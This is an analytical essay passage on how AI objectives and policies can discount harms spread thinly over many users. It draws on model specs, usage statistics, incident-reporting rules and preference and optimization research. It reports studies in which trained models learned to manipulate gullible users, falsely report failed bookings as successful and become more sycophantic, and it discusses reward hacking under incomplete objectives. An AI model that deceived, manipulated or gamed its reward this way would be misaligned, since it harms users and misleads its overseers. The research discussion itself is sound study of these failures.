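The warning may still be a good idea. Suppose that each time it appears, it saves one reader in a million from an accident that would have shortened their life by a year. It then saves 100 years of life a day and takes up 95 years of reading time, so it is just about worth having if a year of reading time matters as much as a year of life. A designer who rounded the 30 seconds to zero would keep the warning even if it helped only one reader in a billion, while one who rounded the one-in-a-million chance to zero would remove it even if it took one second to read. Philosophers dispute whether short delays for many people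 can ever outweigh years of life for a few, but both designers have already made a mistake by ignoring one of the two effects.

Considering one reader leads to the same decision as considering 100 million. Each reader loses 30 seconds and gains an expected 32 seconds of life, so a model that counted both in full could decide correctly about a single response. Considering the whole policy helps mainly when a designer or a model would otherwise round small effects down to zero, since 95 years a day is harder to dismiss than 30 seconds. It is necessary when the effects of many responses don't simply add up, as in the election. It also helps in judging how much work a small improvement deserves. An engineer who spent a year making the warning one second shorter would save users a total of about three years every day.

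### Imagining a thousand users

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have, includes an exercise in which Claude imagines that 1,000 different users have sent the same message and looks for the best response given everyone who might plausibly have sent it. Anthropic's reason is that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". If the users ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should answer. It should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making the gas.

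The exercise helps decide who counts as being in the same position, a problem that came up with probability cutoffs. Here the group is everyone who might send that message in that context. Claude can't tell these people apart, so it can't help the honest ones and refuse the rest.

Whether Claude should help with a task depends on the possible harm and benefit, as well as on how many of the people asking have bad intentions. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse some tasks even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. It thinks other tasks would be fine even if most of the people asking meant harm, because those people could do little damage or because the other users would benefit greatly.

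If one user in a million would misuse an answer that is worth an hour to each honest user, refusing everyone loses the honest users roughly 114 years in total. That loss is justified if the misuser would otherwise kill three people with 40 years left to live. If the answer raises the misuser's chance of success by only one percentage point, the attack would have to threaten nearly 300 such people to justify refusing.

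Someone who took the number 1,000 literally could miss such cases, since a group of 1,000 would probably not include a one-in-a-million user, while 100 million users would include about 100. The number of users to imagine should therefore depend on how much damage a single user could do. Anthropic adds that thinking about policies can help when someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, which is also a way to get around a cutoff.

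Because the exercise is about what different users want, it deals better with small chances of harm than with small effects on everybody. Other passages in *Claude's Constitution* cover small effects. It lists the number of people affected as one factor in how much weight a harm should get. It also warns that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could have "an outsized effect on society", and that a lie that seems justified in one conversation can badly damage people's trust in Claude later. Excessive warnings are among the faults it says Claude should avoid, so the 30 seconds would count for something. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document intends.

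OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, cites the risks of any system that "interacts with hundreds of millions of users" as the starting point for its principle on minimizing harm. OpenAI responds to these risks partly with rules. A rule is a policy that applies in every conversation, so a model that follows one has less need to imagine other users, though whoever writes the rule still has to think about them.

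OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and organized it around five values, including harm minimization. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule from it that models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. The rule forbids one way of discounting people. A model that was 99% sure it was in a test might count other people's losses at a hundredth of their size while counting success at its task in full. It would then neglect real people in every real situation that looked like a test.

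### Rates that round to zero

OpenAI's figures on its own users show how many people a tiny rate can cover. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how often users showed possible signs of serious distress or unusual attachment to ChatGPT. Raicu notes in *About chatbot psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* uses that number to convert the rates into numbers of people.

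| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Every rate in the table rounds to zero at the nearest whole percent. The rates are also lower when counted by message instead of by person. A system that judged each message separately would find signs of psychosis or mania in one message in 10,000, although seven users in 10,000 showed them that week. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs, while the user figure includes only explicit ones.

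These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of these users would have had the same symptoms without it, and some of the conversations may have helped. OpenAI also warns that its detection methods flag some people by mistake, which matters a lot when the signs are so rare. If the methods wrongly flagged 0.02% of users as showing signs of psychosis or mania, that would be 160,000 people, more than a quarter of the 560,000. The true number could be well below the estimate and still be far from negligible.

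Measuring the effect of ChatGPT's policy would require knowing what difference its responses make to these people, but OpenAI reports only how often the responses meet its own guidelines. It estimated that recent changes had cut the rate of responses that fell short by 65% to 80%, depending on the area. On a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model met the guidelines 91% of the time and the previous one 77%. The remaining 9% shouldn't be applied to all 1.2 million people, because OpenAI deliberately chose conversations in which models tend to fail. But if the model improved by even one percentage point in real conversations, about 12,000 people a week would get a better response.

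### Rules that assess incidents one at a time

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents can overlook harms like these. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applies them to ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harm that built up over many minor cases.

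One such case involved the chatbot Grok, which produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour at its peak. A single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but the framework requires at least a 4. The case qualified only because one criterion groups incidents with the same root cause. Psychological harm from conversations with chatbots qualified in the same way. Here, Gomez and colleagues describe OpenAI's 0.07% figure as including suicidal thinking, but it covers only psychosis and mania.

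Their results aren't entirely consistent. They report that both cases qualified once grouped, but that on a scale with quantified descriptions, neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale had no way to combine them. Grouping incidents may therefore not be enough if the scale then divides the harm by type, much as Doris's missile fell below the cutoff because its risk was split between two buildings.

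Gomez and colleagues contrast how two laws treat related incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents. They read it as referring to "a single incident", with no provision for adding related incidents together. They say an incident reaches the law's thresholds if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers technology failures and cyberattacks at financial firms, and they say the detailed rules under it require firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause.

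Suppose a model gives the same bad medical advice to 60 people, and each of them suffers a serious injury. If each injury counts as a separate incident, none comes near a threshold of 50, but if they are grouped by cause, they are one incident with 60 injuries. Grouping them seems right, because they all come from one disposition that the developer could correct for everyone. A lawyer might argue that releasing the faulty model was the single incident, but the developer would have an obvious motive to read the law as counting each injury separately.

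Combining incidents creates a new difficulty when the harm never stops. If psychological harm from chatbots counts as one continuing incident, the alarm is always on and regulators learn nothing from it. Gomez and colleagues propose adapting a method from financial firms, which track fraud losses against a baseline and respond when they exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in how often the harm happens, how severe it is or whom it affects. They cite an Anthropic study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found severe potential for "disempowerment", such as distorting a user's beliefs or judgement, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. The rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025, the kind of change such monitoring should catch.

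A trigger that responds only to change would not detect harm that was already happening when monitoring began. It would also miss a slow increase if somebody kept updating the baseline, just as the victim of the torture machine misses each small step. A fixed upper limit on total harm would help with both problems. Gomez and colleagues mention a Bank of England requirement that firms define the point at which disruption becomes intolerable, which is closer to such a limit.

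Totals can also hide a small group that suffers much more than everyone else. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) proposes pooling individual complaints and testing whether any group makes up a larger share of the complaints than of the population. Suppose a group's share of complaints is 1.75 times its share of the population, and its ratio of complaints to actual harms is at most 25% above average. Its members must then suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average person. On data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the method identified groups that researchers already knew to be worse affected, using only a fraction of the original data. But it relies on people noticing and reporting harm, and it looks for differences between groups, so it would not detect a warning that delayed every user by the same 30 seconds.

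## Objectives that give each additional person less weight

Grouping incidents by cause counts every affected person, but how much each person matters still depends on the objective. Suppose 10 million users are equally badly off, and an AI can help them one at a time, making each one unit better off. It could measure its progress by the sum of the users' gains, by their average gain, or by ln n, the natural logarithm of the number helped. It could use a *bounded* function such as n/(n + 1,000), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. Or it could use only the welfare of the worst-off user. The table shows the marginal contribution of three of the users under each objective.

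| Objective | Second user helped | 1,000,001st user helped | Last user helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gains | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average gain | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Logarithm of the number helped | 0.69 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Bounded function | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Welfare of the worst-off | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These numbers are comparable only within a row, because multiplying an objective by a constant doesn't change which option scores highest. For a fixed population, the average is just the sum divided by 10 million, so both rank the options the same way. Every user makes the same marginal contribution to the average, so nobody counts for less than anybody else, even though that contribution, 10⁻⁷, looks negligible.

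Dividing by a large number can still cause harm if the AI then rounds the result, or if it divides only one side of a comparison. Suppose a change earns the company $5,000 and costs each of the 10 million users a cent, or $100,000 in total. An AI that scores changes by revenue minus the *average* user's loss scores this one at $4,999.99 and approves it.

The logarithm and the bounded function give later users less weight. If outcomes are certain and nothing else is at stake, an AI with either objective still chooses as it would with the sum, since helping more people always scores higher. The lower weight matters when the AI has to trade people's interests against something else or take risks.

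If an objective counts only how the worst-off are doing, the example becomes a threshold case. Helping the first 9,999,999 users adds nothing, because somebody is still as badly off as before, and helping the last user adds all the value. A common fix is to break ties by comparing the next worst-off person, then the next, so that helping any one user counts as an improvement.

### Together or one at a time

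A more general logarithmic objective has the form U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of people helped, b is the value of helping one person, and a sets how steeply the value rises as N grows. Going from 1 person to 10 adds a ln 10, or about 2.3a, and so does going from 1 million to 10 million. The nine people added in the first case therefore count as much as the nine million added in the second, which means each of the nine counts, on average, a million times as much.

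With such an objective, an AI's decision can depend on how someone presents the choice. Suppose a and b are both 1, and stipulate that helping nobody is worth 0, since the formula gives minus infinity for N = 0. The AI can save 1,000 people or use the same resources for a project worth 10 units. If it considers the people together, saving them is worth ln 1,000 + 1, or about 7.9, so it chooses the project and saves nobody.

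Now suppose the AI faces 1,000 separate decisions, each between saving one person and completing a thousandth of the project, worth 0.01. If it treats each person as the first, each is worth 1, and it saves all 1,000. If it keeps a running count, each person is worth less than the one before. After 100 people, the next is worth just under 0.01, so it stops saving people and puts the remaining resources into the project. The people and the stakes are the same in all three versions, but the AI saves no one in the first, all 1,000 in the second and 100 in the third.

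Barrington found a similar problem with probability cutoffs, where the verdict depended on how finely someone divided the possible outcomes. Only an objective proportional to the number of people gives the same total value however someone divides them into groups.

Risk makes the conflict sharper. Suppose a million people will die unless the AI acts. It can save 1,000, chosen by lot, or take a 50% chance of saving everyone. The first option scores 7.9 and the second about 7.4, so the AI saves the 1,000. But each person has a 0.1% chance of surviving under the first option and a 50% chance under the second, so each has an overwhelming reason to prefer the gamble.

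The logarithm is much easier to defend when it applies to one person's income. An extra $1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so each extra dollar to the same person should count for less. Taking the logarithm after adding people up applies this reasoning to different people, so that each additional person counts for less. An objective can give priority to the badly off without discounting anyone for being one of many. *Prioritarians* apply a function with diminishing returns to each person's welfare and then add up the results, so a person's weight depends on how badly off that person is and not on how many others have already received help.

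### Averages when the population can change

The sum and the average can rank options differently when a choice affects how many people there are. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give an example with 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 1. One option raises everyone's welfare to 2. Another leaves them as they are and creates some number of new people with a welfare of 1.5. The second option has the higher sum if it creates enough people, but it always has the lower average, because its average can never rise above 1.5. Each new person also raises the average by less than the one before, so maximizing the average gives additional people less and less weight.

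Tarsney and Thomas show that this changes once the average includes a large enough *background population*, meaning people or animals whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose there are Z of them with an average welfare of c, and an option adds n people whose welfare totals T. The overall average is then

c + (T − cn)/(Z + n).

If Z is much larger than n, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the options rank by T − cn. Each added person counts for the amount by which their welfare exceeds c, and the ten-billionth counts almost as much as the first. This ranking matches that of *critical-level utilitarianism*, a version of the sum in which adding a person is an improvement only if their welfare exceeds a fixed level.

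If we add a background of 10¹⁷ individuals with an average welfare of zero to the example, the average now favours creating new people once there are more than about 6.7 billion of them, which is the same threshold as for the sum. Tarsney and Thomas prove a similar result for some compromise views, on which the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by a bounded function of its size. How large the background must be for these views depends on the function, so they can't give a general figure.

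The real background population may be that large if it includes past animals. Fewer than 10 billion humans are alive today, but Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that at least a tenth of them died each year. That gives about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. If each counted for only a fiftieth of a human, the background would still be equivalent to about 10¹⁶ humans.

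Someone who favours averages might reply that the average should include only individuals whom an agent could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas answer that two agents who act at different times, with the same theory and perfect information, can then reach an outcome that both think worse than another they could have reached. That is awkward for a moral theory but may be tolerable for a company's performance measure. An AI that maximizes the average satisfaction of its current users has no large fixed background population, and it could raise its score by driving the unhappiest users away.

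A background population makes *geometric rank discounting* worse. This objective multiplies the welfare of the worst-off person by some fraction, that of the next worst-off by the square of that fraction, and so on. If the fraction is 0.99 and the background contains 1,200 people, each with a welfare of 100, then raising one person from 98 to 99 outweighs raising another from 99 to 1,000, because the second person ends up ranked above everyone else, where welfare gets almost no weight. Tarsney and Thomas also show that, under this objective, adding a single excellent life, just below the best in the background, can make things so much worse that no number of even better lives would compensate, which they say "seems crazy to us."

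### Logarithmic curves in language models

An AI's choices can look logarithmic even if nobody wrote a logarithm into its objective. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in language models' preferences. They described two states of the world, asked a model which it would prefer, and allowed it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated most questions ten times. They also presented each pair in both orders, because an indifferent model may always pick the same letter.

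They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean. The further apart two means are relative to this variation, the more often the AI should choose the outcome with the higher mean. Across 23 language models and 500 outcomes, the fit was better for more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

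To study numbers of people, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes of the form "N units of X", such as N people from a certain country saved from terminal illness. They fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b separately for each kind of person. The curve often fitted very closely, but they excluded from their comparisons any kind for which the mean squared error was above 0.05.

They used these curves to calculate exchange rates. For GPT-4o, about 10 lives from the United States were worth one from Japan, and about 10 Christian lives were worth one atheist life. The model ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

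The formula gives a reason to be careful with these ratios. If two groups have curves with the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is e^((difference in b)/a). If b differs by 0.23, the exchange rate is about 1.26 lives to one with a slope of 1, and about 10 to one with a slope of 0.1. So a ratio of 10 to one could reflect a strong preference between nationalities, or a slight preference in a model that hardly responds to the number of people. If the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the number of people.

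A logarithmic curve may not show how much weight a model gives each life, either. A judge who valued all lives equally, but whose errors in comparing numbers grew in proportion to the numbers, would confuse 1,000 with 1,100 about as often as 10 with 11, and would make much the same choices as a judge whose values were logarithmic. Mazeika and colleagues found that in more capable models, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by probability. This suggests that the utility scale measures more than ease of comparison, but they tested a general set of outcomes, so the finding doesn't settle what the curves for numbers of lives mean.

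### How stable the exchange rates are

The exchange rates depend heavily on how the question is worded. "Which state of the world would you prefer?" can sound like a question about which piece of news is better, and a model could prefer one piece of news without being willing to let anyone die. In a rerun on GPT-4o with wording that made clear the people in the unchosen option would die, the exchange rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. The order of the groups stayed the same, but most of the disparity disappeared.

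Mazeika and colleagues did test other changes. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs, and the utilities remained highly correlated. But a high correlation mostly shows that outcomes keep roughly the same relative positions. An exchange rate can still change a lot, especially if it depends exponentially on small differences.

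Later work supports this distinction. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on similar choices, both with no stated task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The order of 50 outcomes barely changed overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But the ratio of two outcomes' utilities typically differed between contexts by a factor of about 2.5, and by a factor of about 38 or more for the least stable 5% of pairs. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts. The study didn't vary the number of lives, so its results cast doubt on particular exchange rates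 more than on the logarithmic shape.

The disparities between groups reportedly become much weaker when models reason before they answer. An AI that made real decisions about who lives or dies would probably have time to reason, so immediate answers may not predict its decisions well. But answers still depend on context when models reason. Trhlik and colleagues let their models reason for up to 768 tokens, and found the same general pattern when they required an immediate answer.

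The hardest question is whether forced choices reveal values at all. A person forced to choose between two groups of strangers on a questionnaire may pick one without caring about the difference, and the answer may have little to do with what that person would do in an emergency. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility measurements on seven newer models and found that the fitted utilities correctly predicted about 94% of held-out choices, so the choices are consistent. But the study also reports a gap between these utilities and how the models behave. Consistent answers are therefore stronger evidence of how a model will answer similar questions than of which people it would neglect in practice.

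### One named child or millions

Experiments on charitable giving come a little closer to measuring behaviour, though the money is still imaginary. People sometimes give more to one named victim than to a large group known only through statistics, which psychologists call the *identifiable victim effect*. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested 16 language models for this effect in ten experiments with 51,955 trials. A model had $5 and could donate any whole number of dollars to relieve a food crisis. Some prompts described a single child, such as Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, while others gave figures about millions of people.

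On average, the models gave $4.06 after reading about one child and $3.79 after reading the statistics. The difference was 0.22 standard deviations, compared with about 0.10 in an earlier analysis of studies on humans. The human effect is in doubt because a large replication, which Raiyan also cites, found none.

The models differed widely around this average. Kimi K2.5 gave $1.18 more after reading about one child, and GPT-OSS-120B gave $1.60 more. GPT-5.2 gave 68 cents less, and DeepSeek-R1 gave 30 cents less. Claude Opus 4.6 also gave slightly less, but the difference could have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the full $5 every time, so the test couldn't detect any effect of the description.

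In another experiment, which varied the number of victims, the average gift fell from $3.29 for one victim to $2.38 for 3 million. This discount is stronger than a logarithmic one, because a logarithmic objective never scores helping more people below helping fewer. When the prompts described the victims in full, the models gave $3.60 to a single person and $3.59 to a group of eight.

A gift of $5 buys about the same amount of food whether one child is hungry or 3 million are, so a donor who gives the same amount in both cases might be making no mistake. Raiyan's assumption that a rational donor would give more as the number of victims rises is therefore open to question. Giving less as the number rises is harder to justify. A model that does so may be treating its gift as too small a share of the problem, which is the error Glover called a size illusion.

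Raiyan also tested whether reasoning would help, by asking models to think in different ways before choosing.

| Instruction | Average gift, one child | Average gift, statistics | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

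Ordinary step-by-step reasoning made the effect larger, and only reasoning about cost-effectiveness removed it. This is compatible with the finding that disparities between nationalities are weaker when models reason. Thinking about nationality easily leads a model to the principle that all lives matter equally, but thinking about a hungry child may only give it more to say about the child. Raiyan suggests that each sympathetic sentence makes the next more likely, but hasn't yet checked this explanation against the models' written reasoning.

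Explaining the bias to the models didn't reduce it either. Nearly all of them could define the identifiable victim effect when asked, but after reading an explanation of it, they gave the child just as much as before and gave 18 cents less in response to the statistics.

Raiyan concludes that training on human feedback strengthens the effect. The evidence is thin and comes mainly from Llama 3 70B, where the effect rose from 0.47 standard deviations before such training to 1.38 after it. In dollars, the difference between the two descriptions grew only from 86 cents to 99 cents. Most of the apparent increase comes from the trained model's answers varying less, since it gave the child the maximum of $5 every time. The smaller Llama model offers no useful comparison, because it often gave unusable answers before the training and always gave $5 after it.

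### Optimization or imitation

These patterns probably come mostly from human writing. People often respond less to each additional victim, and appeals for charity often tell one person's story, so a model that learned to predict such text would learn both habits. The untrained Llama model already favoured the child. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, and suggest overlapping training data as the reason. Learning different habits from different kinds of writing could also explain why Trhlik and colleagues found changes between a school essay and a Reddit post.

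Simple imitation of human text can't fully explain models' moral judgements. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that most models' judgements shifted furthest when the wording made the benefits of breaking a rule explicit, while people responded more to emotional or personal details than to that wording. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 favoured the larger group, which also suggests that later training can weaken or reverse a habit learned from human text.

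Little evidence suggests that stronger optimization causes the discounting. DeepSeek-V3 gave 71 cents more to the child, while DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, gave less. But greater capability doesn't reliably reduce it, since GPT-OSS-120B showed one of the largest effects and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B showed none. The closest thing to evidence of optimization is in *Utility Engineering*, where the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions. One question was which painting to save from a burning museum. Answering it doesn't require searching through plans that affect real people, which is where an objective with diminishing weights would do the most harm.

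## How optimization favours harms that are not counted

An AI could discount people without learning any habit from human writing, if its objective left out small harms and its search was good at finding high scores. The argument that this is a characteristic failure of powerful optimizers runs as follows:

1. The system ignores any cost below some size per person.
2. Some profitable options have costs of just that kind, spread over very many people.
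3. Ignoring a cost raises an option's score, so a search for the highest score favours these options over others whose costs the system counts.
4. A stronger search examines more options, so it finds more of these.
5. The more powerful the optimizer, therefore, the more harm it does without counting it.

Only the third and fourth steps are about optimization. The first is an assumption about the objective, and the second is about which options are available.

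### A cutoff of 10 cents

Suppose an AI makes decisions that affect 100 million people and treats any loss below 10 cents per person as zero. A decision that costs each of them 9.99 cents does almost $10 million of harm, and the AI counts none of it.

Suppose some options take money from everybody, and the company keeps half while the rest is wasted. An AI that counted every cent would reject them all. With the 10-cent cutoff, it still rejects an option that takes 12 cents from each person, because it counts a loss of $12 million against a gain of $6 million. But it counts an option that takes 9 cents as a gain of $4.5 million with no loss. Among the options below the cutoff, the one that takes the most scores highest. If the amounts they take are spread evenly between 0 and 10 cents, the AI's choice tends to get closer to the cutoff as it compares more options.

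| Options below the cutoff that the AI compares | Average cost per person of the one it picks | Harm it doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cents | $5 million |
| 9 | 9 cents | $9 million |
| 99 | 9.9 cents | $9.9 million |

Going from 1 option to 99 less than doubles the harm, because the cutoff limits how much harm a single decision can leave uncounted. Stronger search probably matters more because it more often finds options whose harm falls just below the cutoff. An AI that used 1,000 of them could take nearly $100 from each person, or nearly $10 billion in total.

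Rounding errors do much less damage when nothing selects for them. Suppose a decision costs different people different amounts, and the AI rounds each person's loss to the nearest 10 cents. It then overstates or understates each loss by up to 5 cents. If these errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total error for 100 million people will typically be only about $290. If the decision instead costs everyone 4 cents, the errors don't cancel, because the AI counts every loss as zero. But it counts a loss of 6 cents as 10, so the errors still tend to cancel over many decisions. They stop cancelling once the AI searches for high scores, because it then picks options that cost each person 4.9 cents and avoids those that cost 6.

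How much this matters depends on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model in which a measure equals the true goal plus an independent error. Selecting for the measure can become harmful if very large errors are more common than very large true values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that this makes no essential difference when extreme errors and extreme true values are both rare.

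With the 10-cent cutoff, the error can't exceed $10 million per decision. If the options without hidden costs differ in value by hundreds of millions of dollars, the option with the highest score will probably still be good. But if they differ by only a few thousand dollars, an option with hidden costs will nearly always win. The argument is therefore most worrying for a mature service, where the large improvements without hidden costs are already in place.

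### What an incomplete objective does in the long run

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a more general result. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, and each has a minimum level. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so at some point the system can't increase one without reducing another. The system keeps improving its score until it approaches the highest possible.

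Their first theorem is that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise its score.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but the system's objective includes only the first two. To represent users' limited attention, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The numbers below assume a particular starting point and a minimum of zero for each amount.

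| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | System's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, people benefit from the optimization because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement. Its score keeps rising after total value begins to fall, and people end up worse off than at the start. Someone who tested the system only early on would conclude that it worked well.

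According to the second theorem, optimization will eventually push people below any given level of utility, however low, if at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every fixed objective that leaves something out, provided that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of possible states with at least a given utility must be compact.) One way to satisfy this condition is for each attribute to add less and less utility, relative to the resources it uses, as the system supplies more of it.

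We can apply the theorem to people by letting each attribute stand for one person's welfare. Optimizing an objective that left some people out entirely would then push their welfare to its minimum. A 10-cent cutoff is less extreme, because the AI still counts larger losses. If it measures each person's losses from where they started, it can ignore at most 10 cents per person, however long it runs. If it measures them only from just before each decision, the ignored losses can add up without limit, and the theorem's conclusion becomes relevant.

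The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people benefit if designers regularly update the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time, as long as the system doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for them to react. They also show that the system's gains are real if it can keep the missing attributes constant.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes milder consequences. It models an agent that divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, only some of which its evaluators can measure, and proves that the agent puts less than the ideal effort into the unmeasured ones. Suppose two qualities are equally important, each rises with the square root of the effort spent on it, and evaluators measure only one. If the agent's behaviour depends half on the evaluation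 and half on what its designers want, the unmeasured quality gets 20% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%. If it depends 90% on the evaluation, the unmeasured quality gets about 1%.

If this agent had more total effort to allocate, it would improve both qualities, including the unmeasured one. So greater capability helps the neglected people in Wang and Huang's model but can ruin them in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. The results differ because Wang and Huang's agent still gives some weight to what its designers want.

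Wang and Huang are more pessimistic about agents that use many tools, because the number of possible interactions between pairs of tools grows faster than evaluators can check them. If every pair matters, there are at least 55 qualities to check with 10 tools and at least 5,050 with 100. Evaluators who can check five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. However, this calculation weights every quality equally, and evaluators would presumably check the most important ones first.

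Even small omissions can matter in theory. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that gets a large reward for reaching its goal but then has to wait a very long time before it can reach it again. If the objective also gives a twentieth of that reward for being at a means to the goal, the system scores highest by staying there forever. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any amount of error, some objective with that much error is catastrophic. It adds that the objective in its proof isn't very natural and that not every flawed objective is catastrophic. These results show that such failures are possible, but we need experiments to find out how common they are.

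### Models trained on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one task, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful temptations such as drug use. Only 2% of these users were "gameable", meaning the chatbot could win their approval by encouraging the harmful behaviour. Their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

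Among 100 million users, 2% would be 2 million people. Even a group of 1,000 imagined users, as in Anthropic's exercise, would include about 20 of them. The objective counted these users' thumbs-up as a benefit, with the same weight as anyone else's, but left out the harm to them. Giving the minority's ratings more weight would therefore have made things worse.

The usual safeguards worked poorly. Tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with users of whom 2% were gameable. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of it.

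In another task, the model learned to lie to users by saying that a failed booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. This is good evidence for the third step of the argument, because blocking one harm led training to favour another that the filter often missed.

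The evidence for the fourth step is weaker. The harmful behaviour grew more extreme as training went on, and it also appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. But when Williams and colleagues tried to optimize over longer conversations, training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly. Their users were also simulated, and they admit that some of the feedback was unrealistic.

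A theorem by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explains when more optimization makes a behaviour more common. In their idealized model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of optimization. The change in how often a behaviour occurs is

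Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

where g is 1 for replies that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest, Z is the average of e^(βr), and the covariance is taken over the original model's replies. So a bad behaviour becomes more common exactly when it tends to go with a high value of e^(βr).

Suppose a model originally agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and otherwise corrects it. The table shows how often it agrees after training with three different rewards. In the last column, corrections score 1 and agreeing replies score 0, except for one in 100, which scores 5.

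| Strength β | Agreement scores 1, correction 0 | Correction scores 1, agreement 0 | Correction scores 1, agreement rarely scores 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% | 19% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% | 88% |

The same optimization makes the model more sycophantic under one reward and less so under another. As Shapira and colleagues put it, optimization pressure "can amplify but does not create these biases". The reward in the last column is more troubling. It strongly favours correction on average, and moderate optimization slightly reduces sycophancy. But stronger optimization selects the rare replies with very high scores, and sycophancy then rises sharply, which tests on a weaker optimizer would not have shown.

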